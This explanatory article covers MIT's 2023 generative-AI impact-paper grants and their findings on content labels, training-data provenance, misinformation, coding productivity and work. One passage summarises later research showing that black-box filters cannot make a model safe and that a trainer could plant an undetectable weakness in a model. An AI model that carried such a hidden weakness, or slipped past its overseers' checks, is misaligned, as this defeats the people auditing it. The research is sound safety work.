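# MIT President Sally Kornbluth's 2023 call for papers on the impact of generative AI

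## What did MIT ask for, and how were the papers chosen and published?

In July 2023, MIT President Sally Kornbluth and Provost Cynthia Barnhart, the university's chief academic officer, invited MIT researchers to apply for funding to write short papers on how generative AI would affect society and what people should do about it. MIT funded 43 projects in two rounds. The papers began to appear in March 2024 in a free online collection, *An MIT Exploration of Generative AI: From Novel Chemicals to Opera*.

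Generative AI systems produce text, images, code, sound or designs after learning patterns from large collections of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are generative AI systems that learn from text. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by the following summer schools, companies and governments were making decisions about the technology with little research to guide them. Kornbluth had become president in January 2023, and at her inauguration that spring she had already committed MIT to helping society "come to grips with the tectonic forces of artificial intelligence", a line that she and Barnhart repeated in their letter to colleagues.

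### The letter of July 13, 2023

In *Call for proposals*, Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023) wrote that MIT had an opportunity to promote responsible uses of generative AI, inform the public conversation and encourage far-sighted policy. They offered to fund 10-page "impact papers", each giving a roadmap, policy recommendations or a call for action. The papers were intended for industry leaders, other universities, policymakers and the general public. This readership and the page limit suited advice and argument better than detailed reports of experiments, although some teams did run experiments.

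Any MIT faculty member or principal investigator (a researcher who heads their own projects) could apply, alone or in a group, and Kornbluth and Barnhart particularly encouraged teams that crossed disciplines. Applicants submitted a one-page abstract and a short explanation of their budget, which had to be between $50,000 and $100,000. Abstracts were due on August 15, about a month after the letter went out. Applicants would hear by September 1, and those selected would have until November 15, about eleven weeks, to finish their papers.

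The letter included eight sample topics:

- making new materials that serve climate and sustainability goals
- medicine, health and the life sciences
- workers and their jobs
- privacy and cybersecurity
- school and university education
- the ethical deployment of products
- the global economy
- particular job sectors, such as software development, customer care and manufacturing

Most of these are areas where people might use the technology, and only two (cybersecurity and privacy, and ethical deployment) are directly about something that could go wrong. These topics were examples, and Kornbluth and Barnhart also welcomed work on the core methods of generative AI and on its effects on "nearly any aspect of our society".

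### Selection and money

The call drew 75 proposals, according to MIT News' *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*. A committee of 19 faculty members from a dozen departments judged them, with three members reading each one-page abstract. Four professors then made the final recommendations: the philosopher Caspar Hare; the cryptographer Ron Rivest; Dan Huttenlocher, dean of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing; and Asu Ozdaglar, the college's deputy dean and head of the electrical engineering and computer science department.

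Kornbluth and Barnhart listed no criteria for choosing among the abstracts, and MIT News gave none afterwards. Ozdaglar also helped lead two winning projects, one on education in AI and one on generative AI and "alternative facts". Such overlaps are hard to avoid when a university judges its own staff, and committees usually have the member step aside. MIT News did not describe how this committee handled them.

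In this first round, 27 projects each won a seed grant, a small award for the first stage of a research project. The grants ranged from $50,000 to $70,000, well below the $100,000 that applicants could request. MIT also gave the teams an extra month, moving the deadline to December 15. Judging by their titles, about half of the projects dealt with work, education, or the design of materials and products. Others covered subjects such as companionship with chatbots, the labelling of AI-made content, and data provenance (the record of where training data came from, who made it, and on what terms it may be used). Eleven projects had at least one author from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences.

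Some of the money came from Thomas Tull, an investor who sat on the engineering dean's advisory council. He told MIT News that AI had been "the subject of endless speculation" and that he wanted some of the country's best minds to lead a more meaningful public discussion. MIT News did not report how much he gave.

On October 24, about a month before MIT held a week of symposia on generative AI, the president and provost opened a second round. In *New call for proposals*, Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023) said they were doing so because of the number and quality of the first proposals. The format stayed the same, but they now advertised grants of $50,000 to $70,000 from the start and gave people more time. Abstracts were due on December 18, decisions on January 19 and papers on May 15, 2024. They also added scientific discovery, as well as design and creativity, to the sample topics, separated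 climate from materials, and removed the item on particular job sectors.

This time MIT received 53 proposals, and the same committee chose 16, as MIT News reported in *Second round of seed grants awarded to MIT scholars*. Tull again contributed. MIT announced the awards in March 2024, about two months after applicants were due to hear. At least four of the 16 projects concerned art, music or the creative economy, a larger share than in the first round, and the new wording on creativity may have helped. Kornbluth and Barnhart had restricted the second round to people outside the winning first-round teams. The rule seems to have been flexible, since Alex Pentland, a computer scientist who co-led two first-round projects, also helped lead a second-round project on privacy.

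| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date of call | July 13, 2023 | October 24, 2023 |
| Proposals | 75 | 53 |
| Awards | 27 | 16 |
| Success rate | 36% | 30% |
| Size of each award | $50,000–$70,000 | $50,000–$70,000 |
| Implied total | $1.35–1.89 million | $0.80–1.12 million |
| Deadline for papers | December 15, 2023 | May 15, 2024 |

Across both rounds, about one in three proposals won funding. At the published range of $50,000 to $70,000 each, the 43 awards would total about $2.2 million to $3.0 million.

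### Publication before peer review

The first papers came out on March 28, 2024, as preprints, which are made public before independent specialists formally review them and ask for changes. In *AI Impact Papers*, Kornbluth (2024) called this early release an "unusual step" and justified it by the speed of the field and the importance of its consequences. She wrote that selected MIT experts had read the papers. Early release is sensible for advice that could be out of date within a year, but the findings are provisional, and the only people known to have checked them before release worked at the same institution as the authors.

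MIT Open Publishing Services (MITops) hosts the collection. MIT Press (2024) described MITops as its MIT-branded hosting and publishing service for scholars. The papers are free to read. The one on visual artists has a Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit the authors.

MIT had funded 27 first-round projects, but Brown, an editor at MIT's business school, counted only 25 papers in the collection in *Accelerated research about generative AI from MIT Sloan*. Neither Brown nor Kornbluth, in her release letter, explained why the other two were missing. Those teams may have finished late or published elsewhere. Brown and some other MIT pages date the call to the fall of 2023, but the original letter is from July. The first teams received their grants and the second call went out that fall.

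Kornbluth expected to make a similar announcement once the second-round papers were ready, but none seems to have followed. At least two of the 16 projects in that round produced papers for the collection. The one on visual artists is dated August 28, 2024, and one on musical instruments is from that September. The published file on visual artists still had a placeholder in a caption where a picture credit should have gone, a sign that MIT edited the preprints lightly.

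It is also unclear whether anyone still maintains the collection's website. A directory of civic technology projects linked to the site's copy of a first-round paper by Tsai, Pentland and colleagues (2024), *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, in an entry last modified in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that the site is maintained. Readers who search for the papers elsewhere may have to allow for changed titles. MIT had announced the Tsai and Pentland project as "Direct Democracy and Generative AI", and several other teams also renamed theirs between the award and publication.

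### From chemicals to opera

The "novel chemicals" in the collection's title fit a first-round project called "Closing the Execution Gap in Generative AI for Chemicals and Materials". The execution gap is the difference between what an AI system can propose and what a laboratory can make and measure. The project had ten leaders, more than any other in either round. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026), one of those leaders, the chemical engineer Connor Coley, describes the search for a new medicine or catalyst as a loop in which chemists design a candidate, make it, test it, learn from the result and start again. AI has sped up design, but making and testing remain slow. A complicated molecule can take months or years to produce, and the molecules that score best on a computer often perform worse than expected once made.

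Robots help only partly. As a graduate student, Coley worked on a system that used AI to plan reactions for drug molecules and a robotic platform to carry them out, but it worked "only within narrow boundaries". He compares the recipes AI writes today to a classroom exercise in which children tell a robot how to make a peanut butter sandwich and find they left out most of the steps. Powders stick, liquids can be too thick to handle, and a successful reaction can still give an ambiguous result. Coley therefore wants to judge automated laboratories by how much they speed up learning, because counting experiments would favor labs that run many useless ones.

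Another response is to change which compounds the AI proposes. Schmidt Sciences' *A Shortcut Through Chemical Space* describes SynFormer, a later system of Coley's that designs a compound by first working out how to make it. This should remove many candidates that cannot be synthesized. But the planned recipe still has to work in the lab, and in 2026 Coley was still calling the execution gap the central challenge for automated chemistry.

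The composer Tod Machover led the first-round project "AI for Musical Discovery". In the resulting paper, Singh and colleagues argue that the real promise of generative AI lies in widening people's musical horizons, both individually and as communities, and they sketch tools that would support creativity and learning. Such tools would need what they call musical common sense, the intuitive grasp people have of how a piece is built, what it makes people feel and what it means in its social setting. Singh and colleagues think that current techniques and datasets do not capture this. They offer their article as an invitation to further work, so it is best read as a research agenda.

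Generators that turn a short text prompt into a finished song leave a performer with little to do. *Developing Symbiotic Virtuosity* (Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues, 2024), a second-round paper, proposes building the AI into the instrument instead, where it can respond to the musician in real time. "Symbiotic virtuosity" is the paper's term for the new kind of skill a player might develop with such an instrument. The team tried the idea with the keyboardist Jordan Rudess in a performance at the MIT Media Lab in April 2024, and the paper gives guidelines for showing an audience what the AI is doing. One concert with a Grammy-winning player shows that the approach can work on stage, but not what less accomplished musicians would get from it.

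The paper on visual artists is the least hopeful of these. In *Visual Artists, Technological Shock, and Generative AI*, Jones, Gupta and Ritchie (2024) compare image generators with the printing press, photography and cinema, each of which unsettled artists before it gave them new forms. They call such an episode a "technoshock" and say it becomes productive only after people have encountered, criticised, adapted to and modified the tool. Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist, took up photography early and used portraits to counter racist caricature. After the First World War, the Dada artists cut up printed photographs and rearranged them into collages that commented on their society.

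Jones and colleagues see a deeper threat this time. An image generator learns from existing pictures, most of them photographic, representational and Western. It then blends them so smoothly that the sources are no longer visible, a result that the three call "pastiche" and compare to bad Surrealism. In a collage, by contrast, the joins show, and the viewer has to think about why the pieces are together. Jones and colleagues find a precedent for the generator in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), in which 36 pupils turn the cranks of an engine and four scribes write down the phrases that come up. Swift meant the engine as satire, though computer scientists like to cite it as an early creative machine. It could only shuffle fragments of existing language, and nobody would have wanted to read the results.

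This verdict may be too harsh. Jones and colleagues recount that Charles Baudelaire dismissed photography as banal in the nineteenth century, yet it went on to become an art. Their best reply is their point about training data, since a camera can record something that no earlier picture showed. But they also report that artists who assemble their own training sets or write their own code make more interesting work with the technology. This suggests that part of the problem is closed commercial products, which people could fix. Their claim that generative tools dampen students' creativity is less well supported. They call the effect "immediately obvious to educators" but offer no measurements.

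Jones and colleagues make a stronger case on bias, with the Middle East and North Africa as their main example. Much of the older imagery of the region comes from colonial photographers, missionaries and European painters of exotic scenes, and one catalogue of styles for the image generator Midjourney includes "Orientalism". They argue that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) cannot fully correct this bias, because many of the pictures and descriptions that would portray the region differently are missing from the archive.

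Jones and colleagues propose public ownership. They want governments and foundations to fund an open image collection that artists, scholars and communities can label and correct, along with models and interfaces that outsiders can inspect. Artists could tag posted work to keep it out of future training sets, and an identifier like a book's ISBN would help enforce copyright. They also expect a single public repository to use less energy than the overlapping systems of competing companies. It would do so only if the companies gave up their own datasets, and a public archive alone would not give them a reason to.

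## Which risks did the papers address, and what did they advise?

Most of the harms named in the 43 project titles already worried people in 2023. Several projects on MIT News's first-round list dealt with misinformation or with telling people when they are looking at AI output. Others covered research integrity, inequality at work, environmental harm, the right to one's own voice, and what happens to people who confide in chatbots. The second-round list from MIT News added privacy. Racial bias appears in the titles mainly as a problem AI might help solve, as in a project on "harnessing generative AI to combat systemic racism".

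No title mentions people losing control of AI systems or using AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. The call had not prompted applicants to think about either risk. In October 2023 Kornbluth and Barnhart widened one sample topic from the ethical deployment of products to the "societal impact and ethical deployment of AI models", but went no further. Titles are only a rough guide to the papers' content, though. The chemicals project's full title ended with "Freeways or Safeguards", so its leaders may well have considered dangerous compounds.

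The closest title is "Robust and Reliable Systems for Generative AI", a second-round project led by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. To a cryptographer, a robust system keeps working when somebody tries to break it. This matters as much for preventing ordinary fraud as for keeping control of powerful AI, and it is unclear from the title which of these the three had in mind.

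Their later interests come close to the question of control. Kalai told Woods (2025), in *The Expanding Frontier of Modern Cryptography with MIT CSAIL Professor Yael Kalai*, that cryptographers should work out how to check an AI system's computations. This is harder than checking a rented computer's work, because the user of an AI system cannot specify how it should reach an answer. The three also help run an ML and cryptography reading group. In October 2025 Greg Gluch, who works with Goldwasser, presented a proof there that filters that treat a model as a black box cannot by themselves make it safe, and concluded that auditors need access to its inner workings. A week later Neekon Vafa showed how someone training a model could plant a weakness that no statistical test would find, even with full access to the model. These results came from other researchers after the MIT grants, so they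 are weak evidence of what the impact paper covered.

### Labels on AI-made content

In July 2023, seven leading technology companies pledged at a White House summit to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, argued that anyone designing a label for such content should first decide what it is for. A process-based label tells viewers how somebody made a picture or video, while an impact-based label warns them that it could mislead.

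A process-based label would flag a family photo if someone had used AI to remove strangers from it, even though the edit deceives nobody. It would miss real footage spliced without AI to misrepresent an event. An impact-based label would flag the footage but not the photo.

A label's purpose also affects how a platform should treat the labeled post. Wittenberg and colleagues wanted process-based labels to be neutral in tone and not to affect a post's ranking, since much AI-made content is harmless. They thought platforms should perhaps show misleading posts to fewer people. Process-based labels may be easier to apply, because they depend on how someone made an image rather than whether it is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral description more readily.

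But process-based labels, though meant only to inform, could make people doubt accurate content. Members of the team had asked people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China how well nine terms described twenty types of content. People linked "AI-generated" most consistently with content made by AI, whether or not it was misleading, and linked "manipulated" and "deepfake" with deception. Yet they said either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place. If some fakes carry labels, viewers may also assume that everything without one is genuine, which Wittenberg and colleagues call an "implied authenticity effect".

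Someone then has to identify the AI-generated content. Many platforms ask creators to disclose their use of AI, but the people most likely to do harm are the least likely to disclose it. Detection software can only estimate the probability that content is AI-generated, and forgers can learn to evade it. Wittenberg and colleagues saw more promise in digital signatures, which attach a secure record of origin to a file when it is created. Signatures work only if many companies adopt the same standard, which the team thought governments could require.

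The 2023 paper acknowledged that there was little direct evidence on whether labels for AI-made media work. The team had run the first of two experiments the month before and later published both in PNAS Nexus as Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In the experiments, 7,579 Americans saw a social media post, with either no label or one of several labels, containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to engage with the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claims.

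The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and used labels modelled on real ones. The second, that December, had 4,356 and combined statements about process with a warning that the image "could mislead people". The table shows how much belief changed compared with no label, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Researchers usually consider a change of 0.2 small.

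| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | First | −0.14 |
| False | First | −0.23 |
| Manipulated | First | −0.27 |
| Altered, and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |

Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "manipulated" lowered it significantly more than "AI-generated", while the difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance. In the second, a statement that AI had made the image lowered belief by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.14 for the warning about misleading people, so a harm warning does not always work better than a statement about AI use. Using both lowered belief the most, but neither made the other more effective.

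The label's purpose mattered more for what people said they would do. Overall, labels slightly reduced people's stated willingness to share a post, by 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. Labels that only marked content as AI-generated tended to have little effect on engagement, so a platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake probably also needs to warn people about the deception.

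Every image in these experiments was misleading, so they could not measure how much labels damage trust in accurate AI-made content, one of the main concerns in the 2023 paper. They also recorded what people said they would do, and image generators have improved a great deal since 2023.

Labels may have even less effect on how persuasive written arguments are. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose about as much among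 readers who saw the AI label as among those who saw no label, even though almost 95% of the first group believed the label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the study does not rule out a small effect.

The two sets of results are compatible. A fake photograph persuades people because they take it as evidence that something happened, and it loses most of that value once they learn that AI made it. But readers can judge an argument about college sports on its merits, whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected factual errors in the messages, chose policies on which few people had firm views, and described the AI as an expert. A label might weaken a message's effect more if the message is false or comes from a source readers distrust.

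Lawmakers have moved towards labelling, mostly of the process-based kind. Wittenberg and colleagues note that California passed a law in September 2024 that provides for "clear, conspicuous" disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires labels on certain types of AI-generated media. Meta, Google and TikTok have also introduced labels. Many of these schemes apply whether or not the content is likely to mislead. These labels give viewers useful information, but the experiments suggest they will do little to stop people from sharing fakes.

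### Records of training data

In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) wanted information about where AI training material comes from, similar to what labels provide for finished images. They published a version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

Developers collect text, images and sound from across the web, often without checking who made the material or whether the maker agreed to its use. The original records get lost as developers merge hundreds of collections into larger ones. LAION-5B, one of the most widely used collections for training image generators, went offline after people reported thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Removing material from a model after training is unreliable, so a developer who finds a problem late may be unable to fix it.

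The paper's title names three gaps. Authenticity is whether data is what it appears to be, which is harder to know now that AI-made text and pictures are mixed in. Consent is whether creators agreed to their work being used for training. Provenance is the origin and licence of each item. Longpre and colleagues found that existing tools deal with parts of the problem but do not work well together, and some have too few users.

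Longpre and colleagues proposed a common standard for documenting data and a library where people could look up important facts about a dataset. Creators would tag and license their work, and developers would publish structured records of the data they used. Regulators would set minimum requirements for larger companies and help pay for the library, while researchers would make good documentation a normal part of academic work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the standard would not reduce AI's risks directly, but they thought people needed it to assess those risks.

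Part of their case rests on American copyright law. A court deciding whether an AI system has infringed copyright has to consider whether the developer had access to the work, which is difficult to establish without a record of the training data. The law may allow developers to train on ordinary web pages under fair use, which permits some copying for a new purpose that does little harm to the original's market. Longpre and colleagues thought this defence was much weaker for datasets that people had written to train AI, because a developer who trains on one is using it for its original purpose. Developers often ignore the licences on these datasets.

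For the same reason, developers are unlikely to adopt the standard voluntarily. A good record would help careful developers avoid infringement, but it would also give evidence to anyone suing a careless one. Companies that already face lawsuits have a reason to keep poor records or to keep good ones private, so the proposal depends heavily on regulators.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of foundation models (large general-purpose systems) to provide a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on, but an artist would need an item-by-item record to find out whether a developer had used a particular picture. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI encouraged agencies to emphasize transparency, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

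### AI explanations of the news

In *Generative AI in the Era of 'Alternative Facts'*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested whether generative AI could help people recognise misinformation. Fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of false claims, and people tend to reject corrections that conflict with their beliefs. A large language model can write a correction in seconds and adapt it to the reader.

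Gabriel and colleagues built a simulated social media site and measured how well people judged the reliability of news with help from a language model. In a second experiment, they tailored the model's explanations to each person's demographic background and beliefs. They reported that the model's help improved accuracy by up to 47.6% and that people preferred the more personalized explanations.

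The 47.6% figure refers to improvement in how often people correctly labelled news as reliable or unreliable, not to how many changed their minds about an issue or stopped sharing false stories. "Up to" means that this was the best result. The number's meaning depends on the starting accuracy, which the abstract does not give. If people started with half the answers right, a relative gain of 47.6% would bring them to about 74%, while a gain of 47.6 percentage points would bring them to almost 98%. The first seems far more plausible. People's preference for personalized explanations does not show whether those explanations made them more accurate.

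Gabriel and colleagues warned that others could use the same technique to produce disinformation automatically. A system that can identify which argument will persuade a particular reader to reject a false story can also look for one that will persuade them to believe it. This is more worrying because the Gallegos experiment found that messages were about as persuasive whether or not people knew AI had written them. Requiring labels on AI-written text might therefore do little to weaken tailored propaganda. Labels might not weaken honest corrections much either, so services that offer corrections could be open about using AI. The team published a later version, *MisinfoEval*, at a conference on language processing in November 2024.

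### Platforms for public debate

Tsai and colleagues looked at the use of generative AI in "deliberative platforms", which governments and civic groups set up so that people can discuss a policy question and work towards a recommendation. They consider social media sites poor places to settle such questions, and paraphrase Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, who compared discussing politics on Facebook to discussing it in a nightclub. Early deliberative platforms let people comment, vote on comments and help decide how to spend public budgets. Some use machine learning to map where participants agree and disagree.

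Generative AI could improve online deliberation platforms by encouraging civility, helping people understand one another, giving feedback that brings their views closer together, and turning thousands of comments into something officials can use. Supporters say these platforms are faster and cheaper than town hall meetings and less subject to human bias. Tsai and colleagues offered a framework for weighing these opportunities against the risks. They argued that a platform should at least preserve people's autonomy, encourage mutual respect, promote fairness and inclusion, and strengthen people's capacity to act as citizens. They also wanted platforms to be transparent and accountable to the public.

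These values can conflict with the features that make AI attractive. Feedback that helps people agree may also steer them towards a view they would not have reached alone, which reduces their autonomy. A summary of 10,000 comments saves officials time, but it can leave out an unusual objection from a small group, and nobody may notice. The framework is useful because it draws attention to problems that a count of participants or a measure of consensus would not reveal. Designers still have to decide how much autonomy or inclusion to give up for a faster result. Tsai and colleagues wrote that interest in adding generative AI to these platforms was growing, but this does not mean that platforms were adopting their safeguards.

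### Artificial intimacy

The sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote about people who turn to chatbots for company, a habit she calls artificial intimacy. In a talk on March 20, 2024, covered by Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), she warned about lonely people seeking comfort from AI and said that empathy develops in face-to-face conversation. Turkle objects to what she calls "pretend empathy", though she admits it is effective. When she told ChatGPT that she was anxious about speaking at a class reunion, its sympathetic reply surprised her. She warned her classmates that chatbots cannot know or hear them, and afterwards they asked her to help them install ChatGPT on their phones. By August 2026 she had a new book on the subject. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception", and complains that chatbots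 still do it, so the industry has not taken up this objection. Turkle's case is strongest as an argument about honesty, because a chatbot can give a false impression of caring even when the conversation makes someone feel better. Finding out whether such conversations leave people lonelier would take studies that follow users over time.

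## What did the papers find about work and energy use?

One first-round team studied whether an AI tool made software developers more productive, using the dated records that code storage systems keep of each developer's finished work. These records make developers easier to follow over time than people who confide in chatbots.

### Copilot at three companies

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. In 2022 and 2023 it was a form of autocomplete, suggesting code that developers could accept or ignore as they typed. To decide whether to adopt the tool, Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer each ran an experiment that gave randomly chosen developers access before others. Economists, including Mert Demirer and Tobias Salz of MIT, analysed the data.

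The impact paper, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, previewed the results from Microsoft and Accenture. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) added the third company's results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Their main measure was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a piece of work and merge it into the project's shared code.

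Giving access at random matters because the developers who choose a new tool may already be the most productive. But many of those with access to Copilot did not use it. Microsoft began its experiment in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and only 8.5% of the developers it invited signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails the following February raised this to 42.5%. By April so many developers in the comparison group wanted Copilot that Microsoft ended the experiment early.

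Comparing the two groups therefore gives the effect of being offered Copilot, which is smaller than the effect of using it. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers divide the effect of the offer by the difference in take-up between the groups. Suppose a company offers a tool to 100 developers, who then average 10.4 tasks a month, and withholds it from another 100, who average 10. The first group completes 40 more tasks a month. If only 40 people in that group used the tool, they must have gained one task each on average, an increase of 10%. This assumes that the offer changed nothing for the 60 who ignored it. The result applies only to the kind of people who take up such an offer.

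The division also magnifies the uncertainty. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by an estimated 3.9%, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could move an estimate) of 3.8. The estimate for users was 22.2%, with a standard error of 22.0. Cui and colleagues got more precise results by giving more weight to the weeks when take-up differed most between the groups.

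| Increase in weekly pull requests among users | 2024 preview | 2025 version (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12.92–21.83% | 27.38% (12.88) |
| Accenture | 7.51–8.69% | 17.94% (18.72) |
| Anonymous company | – | 54.03% (42.63) |
| Combined | – | 26.08% (10.3) |
| Developers | 1,974 | 4,867 |

The combined result is consistent with a gain of 6% to 46%, a rough 95% interval of about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The journal *Management Science* accepted *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* with the same headline figure. In that version, Demirer and Salz thank the MIT GenAI Initiative for funding.

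Adding the third company, which is anonymous, raised the estimate only slightly, since the combined figure would be about 24% without it. That company supplied 3,030 of the 4,867 developers, but the combined figure gives more weight to more precise results. Microsoft has about 64% of the weight and the anonymous company only about 6%, because its teams differed in access for six weeks at most. Most of the increase since the preview came from new estimates for the first two companies, where Brown said in 2024 that the team was still collecting data.

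Cui and colleagues left out a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate for pull requests was −39%, but with a standard error of 37, that is too imprecise to show much. Including the experiment would lower the combined gain to 21.34%. There would still be evidence of some gain, though two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

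The researchers could not read the code, so they could not directly check whether it was good enough to make the additional pull requests useful. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by about 17%.

Newer employees seemed to benefit most. On three measures, output rose 27% to 39% among Microsoft developers with less time at the company and 8% to 13% among those with more. Demirer told Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, that for experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect". But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the experiments are only weak evidence that Copilot helps newer employees more.

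### From autocomplete to agents

In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result from a smaller trial. According to its abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%).

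The two results conflict less than they appear to. METR's volunteers knew their projects very well, and the Copilot experiments also found smaller gains among longer-serving staff. METR timed individual tasks, while Cui and colleagues counted finished work over many months. METR's sample of 16 people is also too small to represent developers in general.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but by then many developers were using agents, which can edit several files, run the code and correct their own mistakes. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

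Becker and colleagues considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that took two hours with AI but 20 without it. People also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but the newer figures do not give a reliable estimate of the speed-up either.

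METR has since tried other methods. In a survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had judged their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which everyone used AI but was randomly assigned a model. People with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. This design avoids the problem of asking developers to work without AI, but it measures only the difference between models, not how much either one helps.

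Studies of company records have larger samples but no random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. They used the output of colleagues who had adopted neither tool to predict what the adopters would have done without one. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. This gain is close to the Copilot result, but Microsoft's engineers already had autocomplete and chat tools, so it came on top of any gain from those. The three authors, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge that people who choose a new tool may differ from those who do not.

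Demirer returned to the subject in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But software releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew without any increase in how much people used new apps.

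These estimates may be too high, since developers often adopt a tool just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by choosing comparison developers who were active on the same date, and they found very small effects when they applied their method to coding tools without AI. In the earlier field experiments, autocomplete increased commits by an estimated 13.55%, with an interval from about −6% to 33%.

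They explain the gap between code and releases with a model in which each stage of production needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, such as reviewing. How well extra output can stand in for human effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is low. If human effort stays the same, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the next stage's output by no more than

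(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where θ is the percentage by which that output initially rises for each 1% of extra code. If θ were 0.5, for example, the limit would be about 1.26. Unlimited free code would then raise output by only 26%, because people would still have to check it.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar bottleneck in records from 718 companies. After companies adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises managers to move people from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it.

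A single figure for "productivity" can therefore mislead. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures in research on coding assistants, and a typical study used five of them. The Copilot experiments are still good evidence that autocomplete helped people finish more pieces of work in 2022 and 2023, but they don't show how much more software a company will ship with agents.

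### Workers, inequality and manufacturing

*Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI* is about who decides how a company uses generative AI. The employment researcher Thomas Kochan wrote it with a team that included the roboticist Julie Shah, according to MIT Sloan's *IWER Faculty Members Win Seed Grants to Explore Impacts of Generative AI*. They argue that employers are more likely to use AI effectively, and to improve people's jobs, if workers have a say in its design and use. The Copilot experiments suggest one reason to ask workers, since 30% to 40% of the developers never tried the tool and Cui and colleagues had only anecdotes to explain why.

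In *Generative AI and the Future of Inequality*, Nathan Wilmers reviewed existing research on how the effects of generative AI may differ from those of earlier technologies. If beginners gain most, as the Copilot results tentatively suggest, AI could narrow differences in output between people doing the same job. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that junior engineers were less likely than mid-level ones to try the new agents, even though the juniors who did gained more. Inequality also depends on who keeps a job, and Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after companies adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff.

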